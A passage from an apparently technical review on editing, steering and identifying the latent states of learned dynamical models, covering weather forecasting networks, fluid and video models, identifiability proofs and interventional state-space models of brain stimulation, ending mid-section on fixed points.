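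Some changes to the starting state were not small, reaching 5 degrees in temperature and 8 metres per second in wind. They stayed within the range of differences among the ensemble members, but the penalty is applied to each variable separately, so it does not rule out combinations that could not occur in nature. Unlike a trajectory from a library of observations, the resulting heatwave is therefore not guaranteed to be realistic, and a single optimized run does not show how likely such an event is.

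NeuralGCM underestimated the recorded peak by about 6 degrees when started eight days ahead without any changes. It also leaves out the drying of the soil, which intensifies heatwaves, so Whittaker and Di Luca think their estimate is probably too low. But a gradient search can exploit a model's faults, as Vonich and Hakim found when most of GraphCast's improvement did not carry over to Pangu-Weather. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend running their starting states in a conventional weather model, which would show whether the hotter heatwave depends on NeuralGCM.

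## Editing the latent state and decoding the result

Whittaker and Di Luca's search limited the change in each weather variable separately, so it could still combine temperatures and winds that never occur together. Editing the latent state may avoid this problem. The decoder was trained to turn latent states into realistic weather or images, so one edit may change many variables at once, in a combination that fits together.

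The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode the recorded history up to time t, which gives the latent state z(t).
2. Change it to z*(t) = z(t) + δz.
3. Run the model on from both z(t) and z*(t), with the same outside inputs and random numbers.
4. Decode both runs and compare them.

The simplest edit changes a single coordinate, for example by raising the fifth number in the latent state by one. But networks usually spread a quantity over many coordinates, so a single coordinate may have no meaning of its own.

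Steering instead adds a multiple of a chosen direction v, which is a list of numbers as long as the latent state:

z*(t) = z(t) + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. To find the vector v, researchers often average the latent state over runs that show some feature, such as vortices, and subtract the average over runs without it.

One can also replace the latent state with one from another run. Replacing the whole state makes the model continue the other run, which is useful mainly for checking that the software inserts states correctly. Replacing only some coordinates can show which of them carry the difference between the two runs, but the old and new coordinates may be incompatible.

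### Why a readable quantity may be unused

Researchers usually find out what a latent state contains by fitting a probe, a simple formula that predicts a known quantity from the latent coordinates. The decoder that Zang and colleagues used to recover a nerve cell's gates was a probe. A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the information, but the model's predictions may not depend on it.

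Suppose a network for the heated house has three latent coordinates. The first holds the room temperature T, the second the outdoor temperature O, and the third another copy of T. The network was trained while the thermostat was running, and it computes the next room temperature as 0.8 times the first coordinate plus 0.1 times the second. A probe can read T perfectly from the third coordinate, but raising that coordinate doesn't change the forecast because nothing in the network uses it.

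Even an edit that changes the forecast can mislead. A probe can recover the extra heating w from the same network, although the network never received w as an input. The thermostat always sets w = −0.1 O, so the probe only has to multiply the second coordinate by −0.1. Raising the probe's output by one unit therefore requires lowering that coordinate by ten. The predicted room temperature then falls by one degree, because the network uses the edited coordinate and the edit produces colder weather instead of more heating.

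### Whether edits follow natural trajectories

Camps-Valls and colleagues write that decoding a latent edit generates "interventions that follow the system's natural trajectories". This holds only if the edited state stays among the latent states that the model has learned to handle and the decoder is accurate there. The model's one-step map must also be accurate from that state onwards, or a natural starting point will lead to an unnatural trajectory.

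The first condition is easy to violate. Suppose a model encodes the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at (1, 0) and 6 a.m. at (0, 1). Changing the first coordinate of the 6 a.m. point to 1 gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and corresponds to no time of day. The decoder will still produce an output, but training has not determined what that output should be.

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed a way to detect such problems. An autoencoder consists of an encoder f and a decoder g that learn together to reproduce their input. They studied variational autoencoders, which add noise to the latent state during training. The decoder therefore learns to ignore small displacements. Leeb and colleagues edit a latent state, decode it and encode the result again:

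h(z) = f(g(z))

In the clock example, the latent response h(z) might move the stray point (1, 1) back to the circle at (0.71, 0.71), which represents 3 a.m. The edit changed only the first coordinate, but the response changed both, so the two coordinates depend on each other.

To measure this for every pair of coordinates, they replace coordinate j with a random value and record how much coordinate k of the response changes:

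M_jk² = ½ × average of [h_k(z with z_j replaced) − h_k(z)]²

The factor ½ is there because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an average squared difference of 2. If M_jj is close to 1, the encoder can fully recover the edit of coordinate j. If it is close to 0, the encoder cannot detect the edit's effect. A large M_jk with j ≠ k means that editing j also affects k.

A large gap between an edited state and its response can reveal a hole, a region of the latent space where encoding the decoder's output does not recover the original state. A small gap is weaker evidence that the edited state is realistic, because both networks learned from the same data and may be consistent with each other even on an output that could never occur in reality. The method also checks only one moment at a time, so in a dynamical model one would have to repeat it at every step after the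 edit.

Staying close to natural states can also prevent an intervention from separating variables that normally change together. In the record of the heated house, cold weather always comes with extra heating, so an autoencoder could store both in one latent coordinate. Every edit of that coordinate would then decode to a combination already in the record, and none could show what happens if someone switches off the heating on a cold day. Neuroscientists face a similar dilemma when they stimulate the brain. A strong current can create a pattern of activity that never arises naturally, so the response may reveal little about how the brain normally works. A pattern within the natural range is easier to interpret, but it may not separate the effects of neurons that normally act together.

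### One edit followed by twelve unaided steps

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a single edit to a model's latent state can move it onto a different trajectory that it then continues without further intervention. They simulated two discs that move without friction in a square box and bounce off each other and the walls. Each disc is described by two position coordinates and two velocity components, which makes eight numbers in total. The network receives noisy measurements of these numbers at the first five time points and once more later, usually at step 7. Its latent state has 192 numbers.

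Half of the network's training runs were altered copies of the other half. Each copy matched its original until one velocity component of one disc suddenly changed by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction. Like the forks that Resani and Shi used, such pairs show how the simulator responds to a change. Because the network was trained to predict the kind of change made in the experiment, its success is weak evidence about models trained only on undisturbed motion.

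Liu and Chen constructed the edit as follows:

1. For 1,024 pairs of runs, they subtracted the latent state of the original run from that of the altered run at the moment of the change.
2. They used singular value decomposition to find the r directions that best capture these differences, and put them into the columns of a matrix U.
3. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the r coefficients, c, from the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change in velocity.
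4. In new runs, they added Uc to the latent state once and let the network run for 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

In the tests, the formula did not use the latent state of an altered run. It did need the discs' exact positions and velocities, which are available in a simulation but not in most real systems.

The researchers first confirmed that the network predicted the altered motion well when it observed the new velocity directly. Without this check, a failed edit might simply mean that the network could not predict that motion.

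They then compared each edited run with the simulator's altered run on five measures:

- the error in the changed velocity
- the error in derived quantities, such as the distance between the discs
- the error over the next 12 steps
- the largest error in the seven numbers that should stay the same at the moment of the edit
- physical consistency, such as whether the discs overlap and whether each predicted state follows from the one before according to the simulator

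A network succeeded if it met the limits on all five measures in at least 80% of runs without contact and at least 80% of runs where the original motion included a contact and the edit changed what followed. A method passed if at least two of three networks succeeded. Liu and Chen tried between 1 and 32 directions. One and two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed.

They then fixed the procedure and trained three new networks from different random starting weights. Each network needed its own four directions. The shares of runs that passed were:

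| New network | Without contact | With contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 91% |
| 2 | 100% | 92% |
| 3 | 71% | 97% |

The third network did not meet the standard in the runs without contact, but the other two were enough to satisfy the rule. Three networks give only a rough indication of how often the method would work on others with the same design.

Much of the support for this result comes from the controls. An edit of the same size in a random direction perpendicular to the intended one failed in all three networks. Edits for the wrong disc or the wrong moment also failed to produce the requested motion. These controls were necessary because the error limits were loose. In runs without contact, the limit allowed an error of roughly 0.15 in the changed velocity, which is more than the two smaller changes. For those changes, an unedited run could have met the velocity limit.

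The four directions found at step 7 also worked without adjustment at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three networks. The researchers also changed both velocity components of one disc at once, using the same formula, which they had fitted only to changes in a single component. The edit succeeded in 90% of runs (the median of three networks), and in 98% if the network's training had also included double changes.

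Edits of position failed. Liu and Chen shifted one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and built the corresponding latent edits. The intended edit met the rollout criterion in all three networks, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. Without these comparisons, the intended edit would have counted as a success. The test also failed to distinguish the intended edit from one for the wrong disc. The shifts may have been too small for the test, since an error of more than 0.20 would still be acceptable if the velocity limit applied to positions in the same way. The result therefore does not show that the latent state lacks position information or that no edit of position could work.

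### Why the state is not four-dimensional

Four was the smallest number that passed among those Liu and Chen tried, and they did not try three. This number also depends on the kind of edit, the time horizon and the limits for passing. They therefore reject the interpretation that the network describes the two discs with four numbers and that the other 188 hardly matter.

The researchers do not treat the four directions as a four-dimensional state, mainly because the effect of an edit does not stay within them. In such a state, the four numbers at one step would determine the same four numbers at the next. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear approximation to the network's one-step map. After one step, only 1.6% of the effect of a change in the four directions remained within them, measured by sums of squares. The share was just under 3% in networks whose training included double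 changes. If the effect had spread evenly over all 192 dimensions, 4/192 or about 2% would have remained. The discs' future also depends on eight numbers, so four could not determine it.

Editing the latent state along the four directions therefore introduces a change into the network's dynamics, which the rest of the latent state carries forward. The directions do not correspond to named physical quantities. Any rotation of the four directions among themselves gives exactly the same edit if the coefficients are adjusted to match.

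The experiment used a single network design and a deterministic world with two discs. Within these limits, it is strong evidence about both the model and the system, because the simulator supplied the correct response to every requested change.

### Steering a model of fluids

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) had no such reference when they edited Walrus in *Physics Steering*. Walrus is a large network trained on simulations of many physical systems, including flowing fluids, exploding stars and chemical reactions. It takes a series of past states and predicts the change from the latest state to the next.

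The researchers worked mainly with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. They recorded the activations, or internal numbers, in the last processing block before the decoder. They found a direction for vorticity by averaging the activations over 18 simulations with vortices and subtracting the average over 10 with smooth flow. For diffusion, they compared flows with the same viscosity but a 50-fold difference in diffusion coefficient. For speed, they used identical simulations sampled at different frame rates.

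The researchers then added or subtracted a multiple of one of these directions at every step of a rollout, and rescaled the activations to their original overall size. Subtracting the vorticity direction made vortices fade into smooth, parallel flow. This could have happened merely because the edit stopped Walrus from predicting any change, since a flow that started out smooth would then stay smooth. So the researchers also added the direction to a flow that normally remains smooth, and vortices appeared. Adding the diffusion direction blurred the boundary between the fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. Adding the speed direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it made the vortex form later.

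The directions also affected simulations of other systems. In a simulation of compressible gases, adding the vorticity direction from shear flow produced more and larger rotating structures, especially along shock fronts, where they would be expected. Adding the speed direction made the shock fronts move faster. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, which has no fluid vortices, the vorticity direction turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues take this as a sign that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation. But a direction that makes curved patterns more likely in the output could have the same effect without representing any shared physical principle.

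It remains unclear whether the altered flows obey physical laws. The velocity and pressure fields changed along with the visible pattern, in ways that looked consistent with a real vortex, but the researchers judged this from images and did not measure how closely the flows satisfied the equations of motion. If a flow was far from forming vortices by itself, creating one took such a strong push that the velocity and pressure fields became completely distorted. Subtracting the vorticity direction sometimes swapped the regions of high and low pressure rather than flattening the pressure differences, as one would expect when a vortex disappears. Averaging the direction over space, which removed its spatial pattern, usually gave more natural results but weaker vortices.

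Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus creates a valid disturbance and then simulates it correctly, simulates altered but consistent physics, or only makes the output look like a vortex. Their experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because they shifted the activations at every step and very close to the output. They could stop shifting them after a few steps and check whether the vortex continues to develop as it would in a conventional simulation started from the same state. They also report no comparison with shifts of the same size in random directions, so some of the effects may not be specific to the directions they found.

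### Steering video models

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. These models start from random noise and gradually remove it from all frames at once, so they do not advance a state from one moment to the next. After an edit, the model continues removing noise from the whole clip.

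Using videos from a physics simulator, the researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at the moving object's location. The probes recovered a rolling ball's direction and speed very well. They also recovered the strength of gravity in a scene with a flying ball, with an R² of about 0.9 in two models and 0.6 in Open-Sora. A single frame doesn't show the strength of gravity, so the models must combine information over time.

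Steering was much harder, and Kneifl and colleagues report it only for the direction a ball rolls. They used 52 random seeds, numbers that fix the initial noise, for which the ball rolled left without an edit. During the first quarter of the noise removal, they pushed the activations in the direction the probe associated with rolling right. As a negative control, they pushed the other way with the same strength. They also tried changing the text prompt to say the ball would leave by the right edge.

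| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls right after the push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolls right after the changed prompt | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Ball rolls right after the reversed push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball still rolls left after the reversed push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The difference between the push and its reverse shows that the sign of the edit matters. This difference would be hard to explain if any disturbance of this size could make the ball turn round. But the last row shows considerable damage, which can't be seen from the zeros alone. The reversed push should have left the ball rolling left in every clip, but in Open-Sora it did so in only a third. In the rest, the tracking software found no clear motion to either side, for instance because the image had degraded or extra objects had appeared.

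The successful pushes used a separate vector for each position in the video. When the researchers averaged these into one vector and applied it everywhere, weak pushes had no effect and strong ones ruined the video before the ball turned. The ball occupies only a few positions, so averaging removes most of the signal and the push mainly disturbs the background. The researchers may have failed to steer quantities such as gravity for the same reason, since their good probes for those quantities relied on averaged activations. Neither the failed steering nor the good probes therefore show whether the models use gravity.

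*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports what looks like much more complete control over VideoMAE, a video encoder. With 70% accuracy, a probe at layer 5 of 12 distinguished clips of physically possible events from clips of impossible ones, such as solid objects passing through each other. Alam then added the probe's weight vector to the activations. At a strength of 5, the probe classified every test video as impossible, and with the opposite sign it classified every one as possible.

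This outcome follows almost entirely from how the probe computes its output. The probe calculates a score, w·f + b, and converts it into a probability. Here f is the average activation, w is the weight vector and b is a constant. Moving f a distance α in the direction of w raises the score by α times the length of w, whatever the video shows. The same happens for a probe of any other property, whether or not the network uses that property.

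Alam also inserted the vector at each layer in turn, always measuring the effect with a probe at layer 5. Edits from layer 6 onwards had no effect, which Alam interprets as evidence that the network represents physical plausibility in the earlier layers. But these edits could not have changed the measurement, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are slightly more informative, because their effect had to pass through part of the network before reaching the probe.

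The study did not decode the edited activations into video, so it is unknown whether any object would have moved differently. Alam names decoding them as the next step. The experiment shows that editing the activations can change a probe's output, but not that it changes any prediction about the physical world.

### Controls for latent edits

The comparisons that exposed problems in these studies suggest a checklist for future experiments:

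- Try random directions. They should have the same size as the intended edit, and a run without any edit should be part of the comparison. A random direction may fail merely because it leads to an unnatural state. A stricter comparison uses the difference between two natural states that is unrelated to the intended change.
- Aim at the wrong target. An edit for another object, moment or feature should not produce the requested result. If it does, the test is too lenient or the edit is not specific.
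- Check what should be preserved. The quantities that the edit does not target should stay the same at first, and conservation laws should hold afterwards. In the world of the two discs, a sudden change in velocity may alter the total energy once, but every later collision should leave it unchanged.
- Stop editing and let the model continue. Researchers should then score the decoded rollout against a simulator or a real experiment, using a measure that played no part in constructing the edit.

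## When latent coordinates can be matched to real variables

An edit can pass all these checks without anyone knowing which real variable it changed. Liu and Chen's four directions moved the discs correctly, but any rotation of the four would have worked just as well. To claim that an edit raised the outdoor temperature or silenced one group of neurons, researchers must match a latent coordinate to the temperature or to those neurons' activity. Whether they can depends on whether the coordinate is identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine it up to stated ambiguities. A model can predict accurately even when its coordinates are not identifiable.

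### Different coordinates, identical predictions

Suppose a network for the heated house has the latent state (T, O), and half of each outdoor deviation carries over to the next step. With the thermostat running, the network computes

T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + 0.1 O(t)

O(t+1) = 0.5 O(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is the new, random part of the weather. A second network stores z₁ = T + O and z₂ = O instead. Its equations are

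z₁(t+1) = 0.8 z₁(t) − 0.2 z₂(t) + e(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.5 z₂(t) + e(t)

and its decoder computes T = z₁ − z₂ and O = z₂. The two networks make the same predictions at every step, so no amount of recorded data favours one over the other.

The two networks differ when someone edits a coordinate, because the effect of the edit depends on what the other coordinates hold fixed. In the first network, raising O by one degree and leaving T alone raises the next room temperature by 0.1 degrees. In the second, raising z₂ by one with z₁ fixed raises O by one but lowers T by one, so the next room temperature changes by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.7 degrees. Since z₂ always equals the outdoor temperature, a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that warm weather cools the house.

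In this example, the mistake is visible in the decoder's output because T drops at the moment of the edit. But video frames or recordings of a hundred neurons would not include T as a separate variable.

The same construction works for any model. Let f be the one-step map, g the decoder and r any invertible change of coordinates. Replace the latent state z by r(z), the map f by r∘f∘r⁻¹ and the decoder g by g∘r⁻¹. Every r⁻¹ undoes an r, so the output stays the same, whether r stretches, rotates or bends the latent space. Proofs of identifiability therefore state what remains undetermined, and this decides what an edit of a single latent coordinate means:

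| What remains undetermined | Effect of raising one latent coordinate |
|---|---|
| Order, scale and zero point | One real variable changes, by an unknown constant factor |
| Order and an invertible function of each variable | One real variable changes, by an amount that depends on its current value |
| Any affine map (an invertible matrix plus a constant shift) | Several real variables may change, in fixed proportions |
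| Any invertible map | Several real variables may change, in proportions that depend on the state |

### Known equations

Knowing the form of the system's equations can remove all of this ambiguity. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (Yao, Muller and Locatello, 2024) studies parameters that stay constant during a trajectory but differ between trajectories, such as the mass of the object a robot arm handles. Fitting an equation of known form to a trajectory determines these parameters completely if different parameter values always give different trajectories.

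That condition can fail even for simple equations. In dx/dt = abx, a trajectory determines only the product ab. The thermostat creates the same problem in the house. Even if we know the form of the room's equation, we cannot use the record to separate the effect of the heating from that of the weather.

If the form of the equation is unknown, trajectories alone do not generally determine the parameters. Pairs of trajectories that share some parameters can help, such as two wind simulations with the same layer thickness. Yao and colleagues train an encoder to return the same values for the shared parameters in both trajectories, while keeping enough information to reconstruct each trajectory. In theory, this separates the shared parameters from the rest but not from each other, so if the trajectories share two parameters, the encoder may return two mixtures of them.

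The team applied the approach to a wind simulator and to real sea surface temperatures. No known equation defines the true parameters for the sea temperatures, so the researchers treated features related to latitude as parameters and tested whether these helped answer questions about climate change. The answers agreed with earlier research, which is evidence that the features are useful but does not directly test whether the method identified them correctly.

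### Sparse and local dependencies

When the equations are unknown, researchers can assume that each parameter affects only a few parts of the system. Suppose two parameters each affect a different variable. A network could instead store half their sum and half their difference, but each variable would then depend on both stored numbers, making four dependencies rather than two. Choosing the model with the fewest dependencies rules out this mixture.

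In March 2026, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, proved when this works. For every parameter i,

∩ Pa(a) = {i}, taken over all a in Ch(i)

Ch(i) is the set of variables that parameter i affects, and Pa(a) is the set of parameters that affect variable a. In words, no other parameter may affect every variable that parameter i affects. The parameters can be identified only up to their order and a smooth invertible function of each one.

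A particle on a spring, with separate friction for horizontal and vertical motion, violates the condition. The spring affects both motions, so it affects everything that horizontal friction affects. But if the spring goes slack near the centre, horizontal motion there depends on horizontal friction alone. The researchers proved that such local differences are enough, as long as the model's dependencies can change with the state. The proof also assumes a deterministic system with a fully recorded state, a known number of parameters, and a learned model that reproduces the trajectories with no more dependencies than the real system has.

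Training can only encourage a network to use few dependencies, by penalizing their number, so the team tested whether this suffices. They simulated four systems of particles, springs and colliding balls, and trained each network eight times. A transformer with state-dependent connections and a penalty on their number recovered the parameters almost perfectly in all four. A network with one fixed set of dependencies succeeded only in the two systems that satisfy the condition without local differences. All the networks reconstructed the trajectories about equally well, so one could not tell from the reconstruction error which ones had mixed the parameters.

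The difference did appear in edits. In one system, only one of two particles was attached to a spring. Raising one of the transformer's learned parameters weakened the spring and left the other particle's path unchanged. In a network without the penalty, edits changed both particles' paths in ways with no clear physical meaning.

*DSReg* (2026) extends sparsity from constant parameters to changing latent states. It proves that when these states are known only up to a linear transformation, a penalty favouring a sparse Jacobian can separate them into individual variables, though variables that affect exactly the same things remain indistinguishable.

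The house illustrates the risk of relying on sparsity alone. The outdoor temperature affects everything that the room temperature affects, so Baumgartner and colleagues' condition, applied to states instead of parameters, fails. The coordinate z₁ = T + O/3 then obeys

z₁(t+1) = 0.8 z₁(t) + e(t)/3

which does not contain O at all. With z₂ = O as the other coordinate, this description has two dependencies, while the true one has three. Choosing the sparsest model would therefore hide the effect of the weather on the room. A further assumption, that each coordinate has its own independent noise, would expose the mixture, because e enters both z₁ and z₂.

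### Interventions that cut a variable off from its past

Known interventions can also narrow the choice of coordinates, but some kinds help much more than others. Suppose someone adds a known amount of heat, u, to the room. In the original coordinates, u is an extra term in the equation for T. In the coordinates z₁ = T + O and z₂ = O, u is an extra term in the equation for z₁. Both sets of equations have the same form, and the heat enters only the first equation in each, so knowing its size and target does not rule out the mixture.

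Now suppose that someone forces the room to a chosen temperature u, whatever it was before. Then T(t+1) = u, but

z₁(t+1) = u + 0.5 z₂(t) + e(t)

The true coordinate T no longer depends on the past, but z₁ still depends on z₂. A model that requires every directly forced coordinate to stop depending on the past therefore excludes z₁.

Interventional state-space models build in this requirement. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, introduced them for brain recordings. In November 2026, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, extended them to nonlinear dynamics. The latent state follows

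x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + ε(t)

The known input u(t) lists the stimulation at each site. The learned matrix B determines which latent variables each site drives and how strongly. The function g gives the undisturbed dynamics, ε is random noise, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mask m(t) is 0 for every latent variable that receives input and 1 for the others. Multiplying by 0 removes a variable's entry in g(x(t)), so only the input and noise determine its new value. The other variables continue as usual and respond to the new value from the next step onwards.

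The identifiability theorem compares two models of this form that fit the same unlimited data, with and without stimulation. In Tolle and colleagues' version, the main assumptions are:

- Different latent states produce different noiseless recordings, through a smooth function.
- The measurement noise is of a type, such as Gaussian or Poisson noise, that does not hide the distribution of the noiseless signal.
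- The noise in the latent dynamics is Gaussian, with the same covariance everywhere.
- The undisturbed dynamics have an invertible Jacobian in at least one state.
- The latent state can take any value, with or without stimulation.

The first result is that the two models' latent states can differ only by an affine map. A curved change of coordinates would stretch the noise more in some places than in others, and the model does not allow that. This step doesn't need interventions. Let M be the matrix of the affine map, so that M_ij measures how much of the true variable j is in the learned coordinate i. The interventions then imply

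(m_j − m̂_i) M_ij = 0

where m_j and m̂_i are the masks of the true variable and the learned coordinate. If an intervention forces one but not the other, M_ij must be zero. Two true variables can therefore mix only if every intervention forces both or neither. If some intervention separates each pair, only the order, scale and zero point of the variables remain undetermined. Otherwise, the theorem identifies blocks of variables. In principle, three interventions could separate eight variables, because they allow eight different patterns of forced and free.

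Nejatbakhsh and Wang's original theorem had the same conclusion for linear latent dynamics and a piecewise linear recording function. It also required each latent variable to depend on at least one latent variable at the previous step.

### Stimulating mice, monkeys and a human patient

Nejatbakhsh and Wang first simulated two models of motor cortex, one with rotating activity and one with an attractor, that are indistinguishable without interventions. Their method recovered the true latent variables and dynamics. They then applied it to two sets of real recordings. In one, light stimulated groups of neurons in mice performing a short-term memory task, either at the start of the waiting period or one or two seconds into it. In the other, 96 electrodes recorded from and stimulated the prefrontal cortex of resting macaques. Nejatbakhsh and Wang report that the interventional model performed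 better than an ordinary state-space model on both. In the mice, its latent variables also distinguished correct from incorrect trials.

Tolle and colleagues' simulations show why good reconstruction is weak evidence that a model has found the true latent variables. They used a system with two stable states and varied the number of interventions in the training data from none to about 600. As the number increased, the correlation between true and learned latent trajectories rose from near chance to nearly perfect. The model reconstructed the recordings almost perfectly throughout, even when its latent variables were wrong. The accuracy of long rollouts was a much better indicator of whether they were right. Varying the strength of the interventions improved recovery more than varying their timing did.

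Interventions could not compensate for a model that was too simple. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, the correlation with the true latent trajectories was 0.93 for the nonlinear model and 0.55 for the linear one.

The researchers then trained both versions on recordings from one macaque and from one person with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted in the brain:

| | Macaque | Human |
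|---|---|---|
| Recording channels | 96 | 99 |
| Stimulation sites | 12 | 50 |
| Trials with stimulation | 685 | 423 |
| Trials without stimulation | 686 | 0 |
| Latent variables in the model | 12 | 25 |
| Pairs of latent variables that some site separates (estimate) | 93% | 44% |

In the macaque, the nonlinear model predicted the response to stimulation better than the linear one. In the human patient, the researchers withheld all ten trials from one site, and a small network estimated that site's column of B from the site's position in the brain. The nonlinear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model's.

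The withheld site was only 3.5 millimetres from the nearest site used in training, and the theorem does not cover new sites. More importantly, any change of latent coordinates would leave these predictions the same if g, B and the decoder were adjusted to match. The correlation of 0.71 is therefore evidence that the model predicts responses well, but not that its 25 latent variables correspond to anything in the brain.

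Tolle and colleagues also used the human model to simulate stimulation at 77 sites, 33 of which nobody had stimulated in the patient. The simulated responses were larger and lasted longer at the 26 sites that doctors had linked to epilepsy, as expected of overexcitable tissue. The researchers treat this as a pilot because it involved only one patient and many of the sites were far from any real stimulation.

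### Whether a stimulation's target is known

In these experiments, researchers know which electrode delivered how much current, but not which latent variables the current changed. The model estimates this through B. The percentages in the last row of the table also come from the learned B, so they are not evidence that B is correct. Even if B is correct, 56% of the pairs in the human model are not separated by any site, so the theorem identifies at least some of the latent variables only in blocks.

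The theorem also requires stimulation to overwrite the targeted latent variables, although a random element in the new value is allowed. An electrical pulse may instead add to whatever the neurons were already doing, as the extra heat did in the house. Tolle and colleagues simulated a range of cases in between, with

new value = Bu + (1 − α) × the value without stimulation

At α = 1, the input overwrites the old value completely, and the correlation with the true latent trajectories was 0.98. The correlation declined gradually as α fell and was poor at α = 0, where the input only adds to the old value. A more flexible model that could represent every case stayed below 0.98 even at its best α. Switching neurons off with light is probably closer to α = 1 than electrical stimulation is, but nobody has established where each technique falls on this scale.

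### Learned models that predict the effects of actions

Robotics researchers face the same problem with learned dynamical models that predict the effects of actions, which they usually call world models. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training determines the latent state and the effects of actions up to a rotation or reflection. One condition is that actions vary even when the current state is the same. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because the outdoor temperature completely determines the heating.

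How the system changes from step to step also matters. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) examines LeJEPA, a method that predicts latent states while pushing their distribution towards a Gaussian. LeJEPA recovered the true variables up to a linear map when changes from step to step were Gaussian, but recovered them less well on trajectories produced by a robot controller.

In October 2026, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, tested how far such guarantees hold in practice. They offer no new proof, relying instead on earlier theorems that promise recovery up to an affine map under ideal conditions. Their model learns how fast the latent state changes and trains on rollouts of many steps. They compared it with three existing models on simulated pendulum, robot arm and cart-and-pole tasks, using two measures:

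- Consistency is how well an affine map converts the latent states of one training run into those of another.
- Rollout agreement is how well the predicted latent state matches the encoded observation one second later.

| Model | Consistency | Rollout agreement |
|---|---|---|
| world2vec (contrastive version) | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| LeWM | 99.5% | 0% |
| TD-MPC2 | 87.5% | 15.5% |
| DreamerV3 | 43.4% | 52.3% |

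LeWM learned nearly the same latent states in every run but could not predict how they would evolve. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 controlled all three systems well despite their low rollout agreement. Neither consistent latent states nor success at a task is therefore reliable evidence that a model has learned the dynamics.

Schmidt and colleagues also used 71 chaotic systems whose true states they knew, observed through a random nonlinear transformation. Adding random disturbances to the dynamics made the states easier to recover, because each variable then moved somewhat independently. The median R² for recovery up to an affine map rose from about 0.8 without disturbances to 0.98 with the strongest ones. At the strongest level, independent runs of a baseline that assumed the state never changes agreed closely, with a consistency of about 0.99, but recovery was only about 0.8. Close agreement between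 runs therefore doesn't show that they have recovered the full state.

For some systems, the team could write the learned dynamics as short equations. To express these equations in the original variables, they first used the true states to find the affine map between the latent coordinates and those variables. This step would be impossible for a real system whose variables are unknown, so the equations would remain in arbitrary mixtures of the variables.

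### Testing the model against matched rollouts

Also in October 2026, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick, in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, asked whether one can find identifiable coordinates inside an already trained model. They started with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into video frames, and left it unchanged. They then trained a small additional network to convert the model's internal features into new coordinates, using extra information such as time or the commands given to a robot.

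They proved that this can recover every state variable, though the variables may be in a different order and each may be transformed by an invertible function. The features must contain the complete state, and the extra information must change the variables' distributions in sufficiently different ways. The theorem also depends on the conditions of earlier results on the training method, so it does not guarantee that any particular trained network will succeed.

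In tests on videos of a falling body, a robot arm and a two-legged robot, nonlinear regression recovered the physical state from the coordinates almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.998 for the two training methods that the theorem covers. But the average correlation between each physical variable and its best-matching coordinate was only 0.63 to 0.70. The theorem allows a coordinate to be a curved function of its variable, which could explain part of the shortfall. For example, a normally distributed variable x has a correlation of only 0.77 with x³. Sandilya and colleagues nevertheless interpret the low correlation as a sign that individual coordinates do not correspond one-to-one to physical variables.

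They then compared the model's response to commands with the simulator's. Like Resani and Shi, they ran the simulator twice from the same state. One run used a changed velocity command and the other a command of zero. They averaged the difference in velocity over 100 trajectories of the two-legged robot, and made the same comparison in the learned model over 25 steps, or one second. For a command to move backwards, the model predicted the right direction and trend, but too small a response. It followed the response to a sideways command more closely. A model trained directly on the true physical states captured the first moments of the response better, which suggests that the learned representation lost some accuracy.

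These matched rollouts test whether a model predicts the correct velocity after a command, but not whether its coordinates are correct. The command and the velocity are both physical quantities, so the predicted effect of one on the other is the same in any latent coordinates. The researchers had also converted the learned coordinates into physical states before fitting the dynamics. To test a single coordinate, they would have to change one physical variable in the simulator, change only the matching coordinate in the model, and compare the two rollouts.

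## Fixed points, stability and changes to the learned law

A change of latent coordinates can reverse the apparent effect of an edit, but it does not change whether or how quickly a model's trajectories settle down. Researchers can therefore study a model's long-run behaviour without first matching its coordinates to real variables. They can do so by studying or altering the learned law itself, which Camps-Valls and colleagues suggest as a step beyond their four routes.

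### A thermostat that reacts to the room

The thermostat in the heated house has so far measured the outdoor temperature. Suppose it measures the room instead and sets w(t) = −g T(t), where the gain g is the strength of its reaction. If the outdoor air stays at its usual temperature, O = 0, the house obeys

T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) − g T(t) = (0.8 − g) T(t)

Four terms describe what such a law does in the long run:

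- A fixed point is a state that the one-step map leaves unchanged. In this house it is T = 0.
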